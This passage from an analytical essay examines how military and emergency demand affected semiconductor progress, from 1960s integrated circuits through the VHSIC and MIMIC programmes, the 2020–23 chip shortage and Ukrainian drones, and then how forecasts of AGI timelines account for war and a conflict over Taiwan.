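Apollo probably mattered more for reliability. Each guidance computer contained about 4,000 copies of one simple logic circuit, so even a rare fault would have been a serious problem. MIT, which designed the computer, had tested the circuits exhaustively since 1962, and by 1965 the results implied an average life of 20 million hours, or more than 2,000 years. At that rate, a computer would have one circuit failure in about seven months of continuous running. If the circuits had lasted an average of 20 years each, the computer would have failed about every two days.

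Large orders also gave manufacturers a chance to raise their yield, the share of circuits on a wafer that work. Slomovic gives typical figures from the 1970s. For a new product, 70% of wafers survived processing, 20% of the circuits on them passed the first electrical test, 85% of those survived assembly and 75% passed the final test, so only about 9% could be sold. For a mature product the figure was 26%, nearly three times as high. Military customers helped manufacturers raise yields by reporting faults in detail and by making payments before the work was finished.

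The armed forces also required a second source, meaning another American company able to make an identical circuit in case the original supplier failed. To comply, firms had to exchange designs and manufacturing methods. This spread know-how, much as OSRD's penicillin contracts had, but here each firm could also use what it learned to compete for civilian customers.

Integrated circuits soon appeared in some civilian products. In 1964 Zenith sold a hearing aid containing one, and Scientific Data Systems, a new company, shipped the first commercial computer to use them. That May the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that Fairchild's low-priced "industrial" circuits had the same characteristics as its military ones, except that they worked over a narrower temperature range.

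Early military work did not guarantee commercial success. Elektronik (1970) reports that Westinghouse, which said it had once been among the largest manufacturers, never made a profit on integrated circuits and had stopped producing them.

### Prices and output, 1962–1968

In 1971 the economist John Tilton published estimates of how many integrated circuits American firms sold, at what average price, and what share the government bought. Dividing total sales by the average price in the table gives the number of circuits.

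| Year | Total sales, $ million | Federal purchases, $ million | Federal share | Average price | Circuits sold, million | Cumulative, million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 | 29.3 | 41.6 |
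| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 | 68.7 | 110 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 | 134 | 244 |

In a 1965 report, the air force estimated that about two million circuits were produced in 1964, close to the figure in the table. It forecast eight million for 1965 and 27 million for 1966, and both forecasts were slightly low.

From 1962 to 1968 the average price fell by 95%, while cumulative production grew about 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings. Wright's law then gives

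b = ln(50.00 / 2.33) / ln(244 / 0.08) ≈ 0.38

The price therefore fell by about 23% each time cumulative production doubled. Mowery reports that Tilton estimated a 20% to 30% fall in cost for early semiconductors.

The uncertain early figures have little effect on the result. Starting in 1963 instead of 1962 gives a price fall of 26% per doubling. A 1965 magazine article reproduced in RF Cafe's *Integrated Circuit Industry* put the average 1963 price at only $20, which would bring the fall back to 23%.

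The change in buyers is a bigger problem. In 1962 the government bought every circuit, but by 1968 most went to civilians, who probably paid less. If federal buyers paid twice as much for each circuit, as military buyers had for transistors, they would have paid about $3.80 in 1968. Comparing that with $50 in 1962 reduces the fall per doubling to 20%. But a typical circuit in 1968 did more than one in 1962, so the price of a given amount of electronics fell faster than the prices in the table.

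These calculations also attribute the whole fall in prices, which averaged 40% a year, to production. Better equipment and research would have lowered prices somewhat whatever the volume, but output rose every year, so the figures cannot separate the two effects. In the Second World War data, adding a time trend cut the estimated effect of production on labour hours by about a third.

### How much sooner did integrated circuits arrive?

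The delay between total purchases reaching a given level and civilian purchases reaching it gives a rough measure of how far military and space orders moved the industry ahead. This measure assumes that civilians would have bought the same amount if the government had bought nothing.

Civilians bought $22 million worth of integrated circuits in 1965. Total sales had been $16 million in 1963 and $41 million in 1964. If total sales grew at a steady percentage rate between those years, they passed $22 million about a third of the way through the interval, so civilian purchases reached that level 1.7 years after total sales did.

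| Year | Civilian purchases, $ million | Lag behind total sales in dollars | Lag behind total number of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 6 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 1965 | 22 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 1966 | 70 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1967 | 130 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 1968 | 197 | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

The lag in dollars was just under two years at first and a little over one year from 1966. The last column gives the lag in number of circuits, assuming that civilian and federal buyers paid the same average price. This lag is shorter because falling prices made the number of circuits grow much faster than dollar sales. The last column is the better guide to production experience because Wright's law depends on the number made.

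Government purchases may have advanced the industry by much more time than this estimate, because civilians would have bought fewer circuits without them. Civilians had bought about three million circuits by the end of 1965. If no others had been made, the industry would have had about as much experience then as it really had at the end of 1964, when the average price was around $18 rather than $8. At $18 many civilian customers would have waited, slowing production and delaying further price cuts. In 1962 civilians bought almost nothing at $50, and it is not clear who besides the government would have placed the first large order. Civilian buyers also benefited from reliability tests that the government had paid for.

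The lag may also overstate the effect. Fairchild and Texas Instruments already had growing transistor businesses, which would have kept paying for better equipment and silicon. Military work also used engineers and factory space that might have served civilian customers sooner. The federal government might have made some purchases, such as those for scientific satellites, without the Cold War.

The federal share is uncertain. In another series that Mowery reproduces, it is 55% for 1965 rather than 72%. At 55%, civilian purchases that year would have been about $36 million, and the lag measured in dollars would fall from 1.7 years to about 1.2.

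NASA paid the consulting firm Mathematica to estimate the value of a similar acceleration. Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976) assumed that the advances NASA contributed to would have happened anyway, but later. Its researchers asked technical experts outside NASA how much sooner the advances had come, then compared the economic benefits on the two timetables. They estimated a "probable" gain of $5.08 billion for integrated circuits. The estimate depends on the experts' guesses about what would have happened without NASA, and Mathematica chose the technologies because it expected them to have large benefits.

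It seems plausible that military purchasing brought cheap, mass-produced integrated circuits one to three years earlier, though these figures don't rule out a longer gain. It probably sped up the invention itself by less, since Kilby and Noyce reached it independently within a year of each other and other laboratories were looking for something similar.

### Britain and Japan

Britain did not build an integrated circuit industry to match the American one, although it had both the idea and military customers. Dummer proposed the integrated circuit six years before Kilby built one, and in 1961 Ferranti developed one of Europe's first families of integrated circuits for the Royal Navy's computers.

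The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, attributes this partly to differences in military support. American programmes were much larger and were expanding in the late 1950s, as Britain was cutting back its missile and space programmes. American contracts paid mainly for development in companies, while British and other European contracts paid more for research, much of it in government and university laboratories. European defence ministries also tended to buy from established suppliers. The comparison supports the view that large orders mattered, but the United States also had a much bigger computer industry, so military policy cannot explain the whole difference.

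Japan is a better test of whether a semiconductor industry needs military customers, because its industry had few. Japanese companies licensed American technology and used transistors in radios and televisions. They made 18% of the world's integrated circuits by 1978 and 30% by 1985. Consumer demand was clearly enough to support a large industry once the technology had become cheap. But Japanese firms entered after American military and space programmes had bought the most expensive early circuits, so their success does not show how long consumers alone would have taken to bring the price down from $50.

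## Military and emergency demand in a commercial electronics market, 1970–2026

By 1970 most American chips went to civilian buyers, mainly because civilian demand had grown so fast. Federal purchases of semiconductors roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, from $258 million to $536 million, according to figures that Slomovic collected. Total shipments grew more than eightfold over the same period, as manufacturers put chips into computers, calculators and cars.

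| Year | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 48% | Federal purchases as a share of US semiconductor shipments |
| 1970 | 21% | Same |
| 1977 | 12% | Same |
| Mid-1980s | 7% | Military share of sales by independent US chipmakers |
| 2016 | Just under 1% | US military systems as a share of world chip output |

The 2016 figure comes from *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). A Department of Defense budget document for 2015 puts the defence share of the world market at less than 0.1%. With world sales of about $333 billion, the first figure implies military purchases of roughly $3 billion a year, and the second implies less than about $330 million. The lower figure may exclude chips that contractors buy for equipment they sell to the military.

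### Why chipmakers lost interest in military orders

Military buyers wanted chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and they wanted to keep buying the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. They also ordered in small and unpredictable quantities, which became a bigger drawback as factories grew more expensive. Radack and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion and stays at the leading edge for only about five years. Such a factory typically processes 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to recover that money.

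The wafers move through the factory in sealed pods of 25, and one pod yields about 100,000 chips measuring 4 mm by 4 mm. An order for 1,000 missiles with five identical chips in each would use a twentieth of a pod. The factory might still have to set up its equipment again for that order and assign engineers to help with the design.

The armed forces began to adapt civilian parts. By 1988 advocates of this approach were arguing that chips mounted on car engines could already survive the conditions the military specified. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, told the services to prefer commercial products and standards where they could. In 2016 chip companies told Radack and colleagues that the Pentagon should combine orders from different programmes, use standard manufacturing processes and behave like a commercial customer.

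The Pentagon's influence over research also shrank. It was once closely involved in the search for the next generation of transistors, but more recently it has chosen to focus on security and other specialised needs, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

### VHSIC, a programme that industry overtook

The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to catch up with commercial chips was the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme. It ran from 1980 to 1990 and cost about $918 million, more than four times the original estimate. The programme's final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (VHSIC Program Office, 1990), explains that the chips in newly deployed military equipment had been ten or more years behind the commercial market, and that the gap was widening.

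Contractors had to make chips with features as small as 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and later 0.5 microns. They demonstrated 29 designs at the larger size and nine at the smaller. One chip, made by the aerospace company TRW, was about 4 cm across and had more than four million transistors, over half of them spares that could replace faulty ones.

Getting the chips into weapons was harder. The congressional audit office, GAO (1985), reported significant delays in the first stage. In 1988 Slomovic found that only one system, a version of the F-111 aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Weapons programme managers did not want to risk untried technology, and the new chips still cost more than older ones. By 1990 a few more products, including a radar processor for the F-16, were close to production.

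Some leading chipmakers, including Intel, refused to join the VHSIC programme, partly because security rules might have kept them from selling what they developed. While VHSIC contractors worked on their later chips, Intel was preparing its 80486 processor without the programme's help. The 80486 had over a million transistors and 1-micron features.

Leonard Weisberg, one of the original architects of the VHSIC programme, estimated that it had made advanced chips available to designers of military systems three to five years sooner. Weisberg was by then a vice-president of Honeywell, a major VHSIC contractor, so his estimate was not independent. It also covers only military use. According to the programme's own final report, leading companies were already working towards the same feature sizes, so the programme probably did little to speed up the development of smaller chips in general.

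VHSIC's most lasting product was VHDL, a computer language for describing a chip's structure and behaviour so that engineers can simulate the chip before making it. The engineering association IEEE adopted VHDL as a standard, and civilian designers still use it. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) concludes that the programme produced no major advances, but credits it with turning American chipmakers towards long-term research.

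However, VHSIC absorbed virtually all of the Pentagon's money for silicon research in the 1980s, according to the Pentagon's own Advisory Group on Electron Devices. Many of the production lines that contractors set up for VHSIC failed after the programme ended, because there was almost no market for its general-purpose chips.

### Gallium arsenide and the mobile phone

A second Pentagon programme, MIMIC, had a much greater effect on civilian products. It ran from 1987 to 1995 and developed microwave chips made of gallium arsenide, a compound in which electrons move more easily than in silicon. The Microwave Journal's *The Road from RFIC to SoC* puts the programme's cost at $600 million.

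The military wanted gallium arsenide chips for missiles and for phased-array radars, which steer a beam electronically by combining the signals of hundreds or thousands of small transmitters and receivers. The chips were too expensive to use widely. *Evolution of the Department of Defense Millimeter and Microwave Monolithic Integrated Circuit* (Pittman, 2007) reports that some 40 American companies were already researching such circuits in the early 1980s, but hardly any had a formal project on how to manufacture them.

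MIMIC therefore concentrated on production. Four teams, made up of 26 companies, shared $225 million in the first main phase. They worked on purer material, better design software and automatic tests that could find bad chips before packaging. Each contractor also had to write a business plan with a market analysis and arrange a second supplier for its chips.

The cost of the chips fell about tenfold between 1988 and 1996, or roughly 25% a year, according to the programme's director, Eliot Cohen. The price of a module for one air force radar fell from $8,000 to about $2,000, which would have saved $12 million on the 2,000 transmit-and-receive modules in each radar. The average price of integrated circuits had fallen faster in the 1960s, by 40% a year.

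In 1986 the official in charge of MIMIC, a programme funded by the Pentagon research agency DARPA, expected military uses to remain dominant, but by the time the programme ended most of the market was commercial. Mobile phones needed amplifiers that could send a signal to a distant mast without draining a small battery, and DARPA says phone designers turned to amplifiers based on the programme's work. Northrop Grumman says its MIMIC pilot line led to a high-volume production line that opened in California in 1994. Stevenson's *DARPA rattles up a half century* credits the programme with leading to billions of dollars of sales at the civilian chipmakers RF Micro Devices and Skyworks.

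MIMIC probably affected where the industry grew more than when it appeared, though it may have brought cheap chips forward by a few years. Pittman argues that there is "absolutely no support" for the idea that the industry would have developed the same way without the Pentagon, because American firms were losing to Japanese ones even in silicon, which they knew well, and so could hardly have led in a newer material. That reasoning only addresses which country would lead. If Japanese companies were such strong competitors, they might have supplied phone makers with similar chips at about the same time.

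The two programmes differed mainly in their customers. When VHSIC began, commercial firms were already spending heavily to improve silicon chips, and the military was a minor buyer. The military was the main buyer of gallium arsenide circuits when MIMIC began, and nobody else was paying to make them cheaply. MIMIC's managers had also learned from VHSIC, and asked for chips that particular systems needed.

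### Does defence research add to private research?

Two American programmes are too few to establish the usual effects of defence research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines these effects using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms.

Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's defence research funding from the country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. The total tends to change for political reasons, such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of September 2001. The method could still overstate the effect if governments raised defence research spending when the industries that received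 most of it were about to grow anyway.

Moretti and colleagues find that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads firms to increase their research spending by about 5% to 6%. If the government spends $1 billion a year on research in an industry and firms spend $4 billion, another $100 million from the government would lead firms to spend $200 million to $240 million more. Firms hired more researchers, so the money did not simply raise salaries. Productivity rose modestly, and private research also increased in the same industry abroad.

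This finding is the opposite of crowding out, but it does not contradict the evidence from the world wars. Most of the budget changes in the study were small compared with wartime mobilisation, and firms could hire more engineers because the armed forces had not already taken them. The study covers research funding rather than purchases, and does not estimate how much sooner any particular technology arrived.

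### The chip shortage of 2020–23

During the pandemic, demand for chips suddenly exceeded supply. In the spring of 2020 carmakers expected a slump and cancelled orders, while people working at home bought computers and other electronics. Chip factories gave the carmakers' production slots to other customers, and the carmakers could not get them back when car sales recovered.

In a survey published in January 2022, the US Department of Commerce found that the typical buyer's demand for chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. The typical buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Carmakers produced nearly eight million fewer vehicles than expected in 2021, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. Buyers needed chips and could pay for them, but several things kept supply from growing quickly.

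The Department of Commerce reported that the vast majority of existing factories were already running at over 90% of capacity. Even where a factory could start more wafers, each one took roughly three months to go through hundreds of processing steps.

Moving production to another factory was slow too. Engineers design a chip for a particular manufacturing process, so another factory usually cannot make it without changes to the design. Carmakers then test the new version for months, because a faulty chip could disable a brake or an airbag.

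Many of the chips in short supply were cheap ones made with old processes. A company that built a new factory for them risked opening it after the shortage had ended, and the chips earned only thin profits. Toolmakers had mostly switched to making newer machines, and second-hand equipment soon became scarce. Buyers waited a year or more for new machines, partly because toolmakers were short of chips themselves.

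Building new factories took longest. The market research firm TrendForce cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that 635 chip factories built from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. Factories in Japan averaged 584 days and those in the United States 736. At the overall average, a factory begun on 1 January 2021 would have started production in mid-November 2022. By then demand for phones and computers was falling and memory makers had too many chips, although carmakers were still short of some parts.

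CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* recommends faster permits and other regulatory help for American chip factories. Matching Japan's average build time would save about five months after groundbreaking, and perhaps more time before it, but the wait would still be well over a year and a half. Nobody has built a large chip factory nearly as fast as the wartime rubber plant at Institute, West Virginia, which made its first shipment within eight months.

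The shortage led the United States to pass the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, which provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing. The largest projects still fell behind schedule. TSMC's first factory in Arizona started about a year late, and Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2030 or later, citing market demand. The shortage led to more factories but did little to speed up the development of better chips.

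### Ukraine's drones

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine built a weapons industry that used parts designed for civilians. Its main product was the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Hobbyists had been racing them for years. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy around 4.5 million in 2025 for about $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each.

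Most of the motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards in Ukrainian drones came from China, where factories already made them in large numbers for civilian products. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it described as free of Chinese components, which attracted attention because it was unusual. Ukrainian firms increasingly made frames, antennas and some electronics themselves, but still depended on imported chips.

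The war led to improvements in the parts that jamming had made unreliable. Manufacturers moved radio links to unusual frequencies, and programmers wrote software that could keep a drone on target after the pilot lost contact. From 2024 both armies also flew large numbers of drones that trailed a thin optical fibre, because an enemy cannot jam a signal in a cable. Pittman describes earlier American work on missiles that sent images down an optical fibre, but the war made the technique cheap and common.

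By contrast, Ukraine mostly just bought large quantities of motors, batteries and ordinary cameras. The orders planned for 2025 would have roughly tripled the number of first-person-view drones Ukraine had ever bought, so assembly may have become considerably cheaper. They would have added much less to the world's experience of making small motors or camera chips. Drone prices are a poor guide to these savings because newer drones often included a thermal camera or a reel of optical fibre that earlier ones lacked.

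### Gallium, germanium and magnets

China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and more than half of its refined germanium, which is used in thermal-camera lenses and optical fibre. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023 and banned exports of them to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban in November 2025 but kept the licensing system.

Prices outside China rose sharply, but producers could not quickly increase supply. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and most germanium comes from zinc smelting or coal ash. A zinc smelter will not process more zinc just because germanium is expensive, and adding equipment to recover germanium takes time. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals could cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a small loss relative to its size.

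Lens makers already had special types of glass, some of them from US Navy research, that could replace germanium in many thermal cameras. The restrictions on germanium gave customers a reason to switch, but the research had begun before the supply was cut, as it had for the wartime substitutes for quinine.

Because these markets are so small, a defence ministry can have a large effect on them. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors. It also guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and promised to ensure buyers for all the magnets from a new factory. In October 2025 the United States agreed to support a gallium plant in Western Australia that could supply up to a tenth of world demand. These guarantees resemble those that created the titanium industry in the 1950s, and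 they carry the same risk that few customers will remain if the government withdraws.

### Military demand beside demand for AI

In advanced chips, by contrast, military demand is far smaller than commercial demand. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its data-centre business takes less than three days to bring in about $3 billion, the higher estimate of the Pentagon's chip purchases in 2016. Military purchases have probably grown since then, and Nvidia sells complete systems as well as chips, but adjusting for either would still leave a very large gap.

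Commercial demand can now crowd out other buyers in a way once associated with war. According to the research firm IDC, supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%.

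In 1965, the US government bought 72% of all American integrated circuits. If a defence ministry spent another $50 billion a year on AI chips, more than fifteen times the Pentagon's estimated chip spending in 2016, it would add only about 12% to Nvidia's current data-centre sales.

For the first year or two, most of that money would raise prices or take chips from other buyers, because factories could not expand fast enough. The US government could also get chips sooner without paying more, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets it require companies to fill its orders first. Either way, the military would get more chips, but total production would rise little. In the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy to Improve U.S. Access*, Folks advises the Pentagon to work closely with chip designers so that it can order the newest products early, though this too would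 mainly change who gets the chips.

Over a longer period, a government could increase total supply by paying for factories, but AI companies already provide much of the assurance of demand that wartime governments once did. They sign long supply agreements and pay high prices, so manufacturers need guaranteed military orders less. A government could probably do more by approving power lines and factories faster, training technicians, or paying for several competing designs of a machine that only one company makes.

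Military orders would matter far more if commercial demand collapsed. If AI companies abruptly cut their spending, guaranteed orders from a defence ministry could keep some factories and research teams going until demand recovered. However, even $50 billion a year in orders would replace only a small part of what those companies spend now.

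## How forecasters have put war into AI timelines

AI forecasters have mostly treated war as a threat to the chip supply, and seldom as a source of orders and research money. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) quantified that threat in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an essay contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

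They listed ten things that would all have to go right, estimated each one's probability assuming the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the results. They also gave rougher estimates for 2100.

| Step | Odds by 2043 | Odds by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
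| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

For 2043, the probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1% and those of the other five to about 38%, which gives a total of about 0.4%. The technical steps make the total so low that leaving out the risk of war would raise it only to 0.6%.

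### A 40% chance of severe war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected other people's forecasts to estimate the risk of war. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a war between great powers by 2043 at 45%, and the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2035 at 40%. Six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stayed constant, that would be 36% over 15 years, though a conflict with 100 deaths could be much smaller than an invasion.

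Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at first leaned towards lower figures, about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042 because a country about to lose its export markets or military position to a rival's AGI might attack first. They estimated that about 75% of such wars would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplying 40% by 75% gives a 30% chance that war would cause such a delay and a 70% chance that it would not.

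The forecasters expected war to delay AGI in many ways. It could destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories, along with the few sites that make essential tools for those factories. It could stop the shipping that supplies the factories, kill or conscript engineers, and interrupt the training of new ones. Customers might stop buying chips, and investors might hold back just because a war looked likely. Many leading AI researchers worked around San Francisco and London, so the loss of a few thousand people there could set the field back by years. Rivals might attack AGI developers directly, and governments might take chips and computing capacity for the war effort.

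This calculation treats military use of computers purely as a loss, so war can only lower the odds. But military buyers of computers in the 1950s and integrated circuits in the 1960s also paid for improvements that civilians later used.

Most of the risk came from Taiwan. The island made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019, and in 2023 its largest chipmaker, TSMC, made all the leading AI chips. TSMC's chairman had said its factories would stop working after an invasion, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software.

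In an online discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out an inconsistency in the war step. It assumes that the world is already expanding chip production enormously, in which case a much smaller share of production would probably be in Taiwan. Sanders agreed that the paper's odds might be too high for this reason.

### What AI progress has done to the estimate

The estimate of under 1% is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They gave a 40% chance that nobody would have suitable algorithms by 2043. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI can also write text and code for far less than $25 an hour.

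They also thought a single company might find it extremely hard to raise $100 billion for a speculative AI project. Nvidia's data-centre business now brings in about that much every quarter. The robot step is less settled, and no AI can yet do nearly all physical work for what human workers cost.

As the technical steps become more likely, the other risks matter more. Suppose the five technical steps have joint odds of 50% instead of 1%. The five other risks would reduce that to 19%, or to 27% if war were left out, so war would lower the forecast by eight percentage points rather than a fraction of one. But faster progress leaves more time to recover from a war before 2043, so the 30% chance that war derails progress would also need to be lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut their odds of derailment substantially.

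### Ngo's reply: events can also rerail

Ngo's main objection was that extreme events can speed technology up as well as slow it down. If a derailment pushes a technology past a forecast date, a rerailment brings it forward to before that date. Ngo suggested three possible causes: an international race like the space race or the race for nuclear weapons, an expensive early AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. With a 5% chance of each, the chance of at least one is

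1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Ngo then added the futures that a rerailment would rescue to those already on track:

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

The total is more than 30 times the original 0.4%. The arithmetic is correct, and gives 14.5% without intermediate rounding. But Ngo defined a rerailment as an event that puts the world back on track, and a pandemic or a ban could still follow. Applying the same 38% to the futures changed by rerailments reduces the total to 5.7%. Of the three, only the international race amounts to wartime demand, and it would give 2.3% by itself.

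Ngo chose 5% to match the derailments and offered no evidence for it. He acknowledged that derailment should be easier if the technical odds were that low, since the few futures on track would barely meet the deadline and most of the others would miss it by decades. With 1% for each event, his method gives about 3%.

On the paper's own assumptions, the history of wartime technology does not support a probability of 5%. War has tended to speed up mass production more than new ideas, and the paper's step most like mass production is supplying chips and electricity. Even if that step were certain, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.9%. To reach 5%, a war would also have to produce better algorithms and much lower running costs.

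Sanders guessed in the discussion that the odds of transformative AGI would reach about 3% by 2053, which means it would first arrive between 2043 and 2053 in fewer than 3% of futures. Even an event that was certain to happen and brought AGI forward by ten years would therefore add less than 3 percentage points to the odds of AGI by 2043. Military purchasing probably brought cheap integrated circuits forward by only one to three years. For someone who expected AGI in about 2045, though, a three-year speedup could move it ahead of the 2043 deadline.

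Sanders accepted the objection in principle. He said he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly given any probability to such events, and that including them would be "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to treating war as a separate hurdle. He considered it one factor that lengthens timelines, and thought a fair list would also include factors that shorten them. He thought disruption usually slows technology but also adds uncertainty, which tends to raise very small probabilities.

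### Would a war over Taiwan speed AI up?

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, argued that a great-power conflict over Taiwan could make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and that the paper had no easy way to include this. When Sanders asked for rough odds, Grunewald suggested perhaps 20%, higher if war began by about 2030 and close to zero if it began in 2041. An early war would leave time for any extra research and new factories to produce results.

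A small prediction market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, produced a similar figure. In December 2025, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave an 18% chance that it would. Its creator wanted to know whether military research would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. With only about 15 traders, the market is little more than a poll of interested people. It will normally be settled by whether a Metaculus forecast of AGI's arrival moves, so it measures changes in forecasters' beliefs rather than when AGI arrives.

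The size of the damage is also uncertain. Ben West, another commenter on the paper, doubted that TSMC was so important, since Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and Intel about two. Sanders replied that losing TSMC would probably delay AGI by a few years but would not make it impossible. Chip designers would have to compete for space in Samsung's factories, adapt their designs, fix early production faults and then wait for new factories.

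### A war before advanced AI

Later forecasts often included a conflict over Taiwan only as a consequence of AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has more computing capacity. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war may come first, for reasons unrelated to AI. China is building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries, and some say its armed forces hope to be ready by 2027. Its leaders may also want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country.

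The essay cites Manifold odds of about 22% for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. The author thought the first figure was a little high and had bet accordingly. Neither market appears to count a blockade, which could also interrupt chip exports. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026.

According to the essay, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts did not mention the possibility of such a conflict. The author thought forecasters could reasonably leave wars out of a model if they said so and estimated how likely a war is.

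The essay originally reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, replied that this was misleading. The author changed it to say that only some of them had median dates in the 2030s for AI far beyond human ability, and acknowledged that a median in the early 2030s still means a 50% chance of such AI arriving sooner.

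A commenter calculated that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave at most a 27% chance that AI would automate programming by January 2028. On those figures, an invasion by the end of 2027 was almost as likely. AI has advanced quickly since then, and little more than a year remains before the end of 2027, so automated programming has probably become more likely relative to an invasion.

Estimates of the damage to chip production range widely. The essay cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world processor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The two are not directly comparable, because a competitor could match TSMC's best chips long before it could replace all of Taiwan's output. The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory was operating. It seems pessimistic, since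 a new chip factory typically takes about two years to build, but that build time assumes a supply of tools and experienced engineers, and many of those engineers are in Taiwan.

War could also cut off funding for AI. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which wars in Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan overlap, and economic warfare brings down the American AI boom while China's industry continues to advance. A commenter replied that a halt in trade between the United States and China could cause an economic crisis that held back AI in both countries. Another commenter asked the *AI 2027* team to revise its forecast of computing capacity to account for the loss of Taiwan.

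### What mobilisation could add

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that a government that came to see AI as decisive during a war might start a secret programme like the Manhattan Project, which would leave little room for safety research or international agreement. But each side would have reason to attack the other's data centres and chip factories, and enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly.

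The quickest thing a government could do is combine the computers that companies already own. If the leading AI company had 40% of the country's AI computing capacity, giving it the rest would multiply its supply by 2.5. That would equal about ten months of growth if its capacity would otherwise have tripled every year, but the government could do this only once.

War might also make governments less willing to restrict AI, because a government that feared losing to a rival would have a strong reason not to slow its own developers down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation and war the same 30% chance of derailing AGI, but a war could make derailment by regulation less likely even as it increased the risk of disruption from the war itself.

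Extra money would probably matter less than it did in the 1940s, because AI companies already spend so much. A government also could not buy chips that Taiwan had stopped making. Mobilisation therefore seems most likely to speed up AI during a long arms race in which Taiwan's factories keep running. The space race, one of Ngo's examples, was a similar contest, and the missile programme that bought early integrated circuits was part of one.

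### Why the expected date matters

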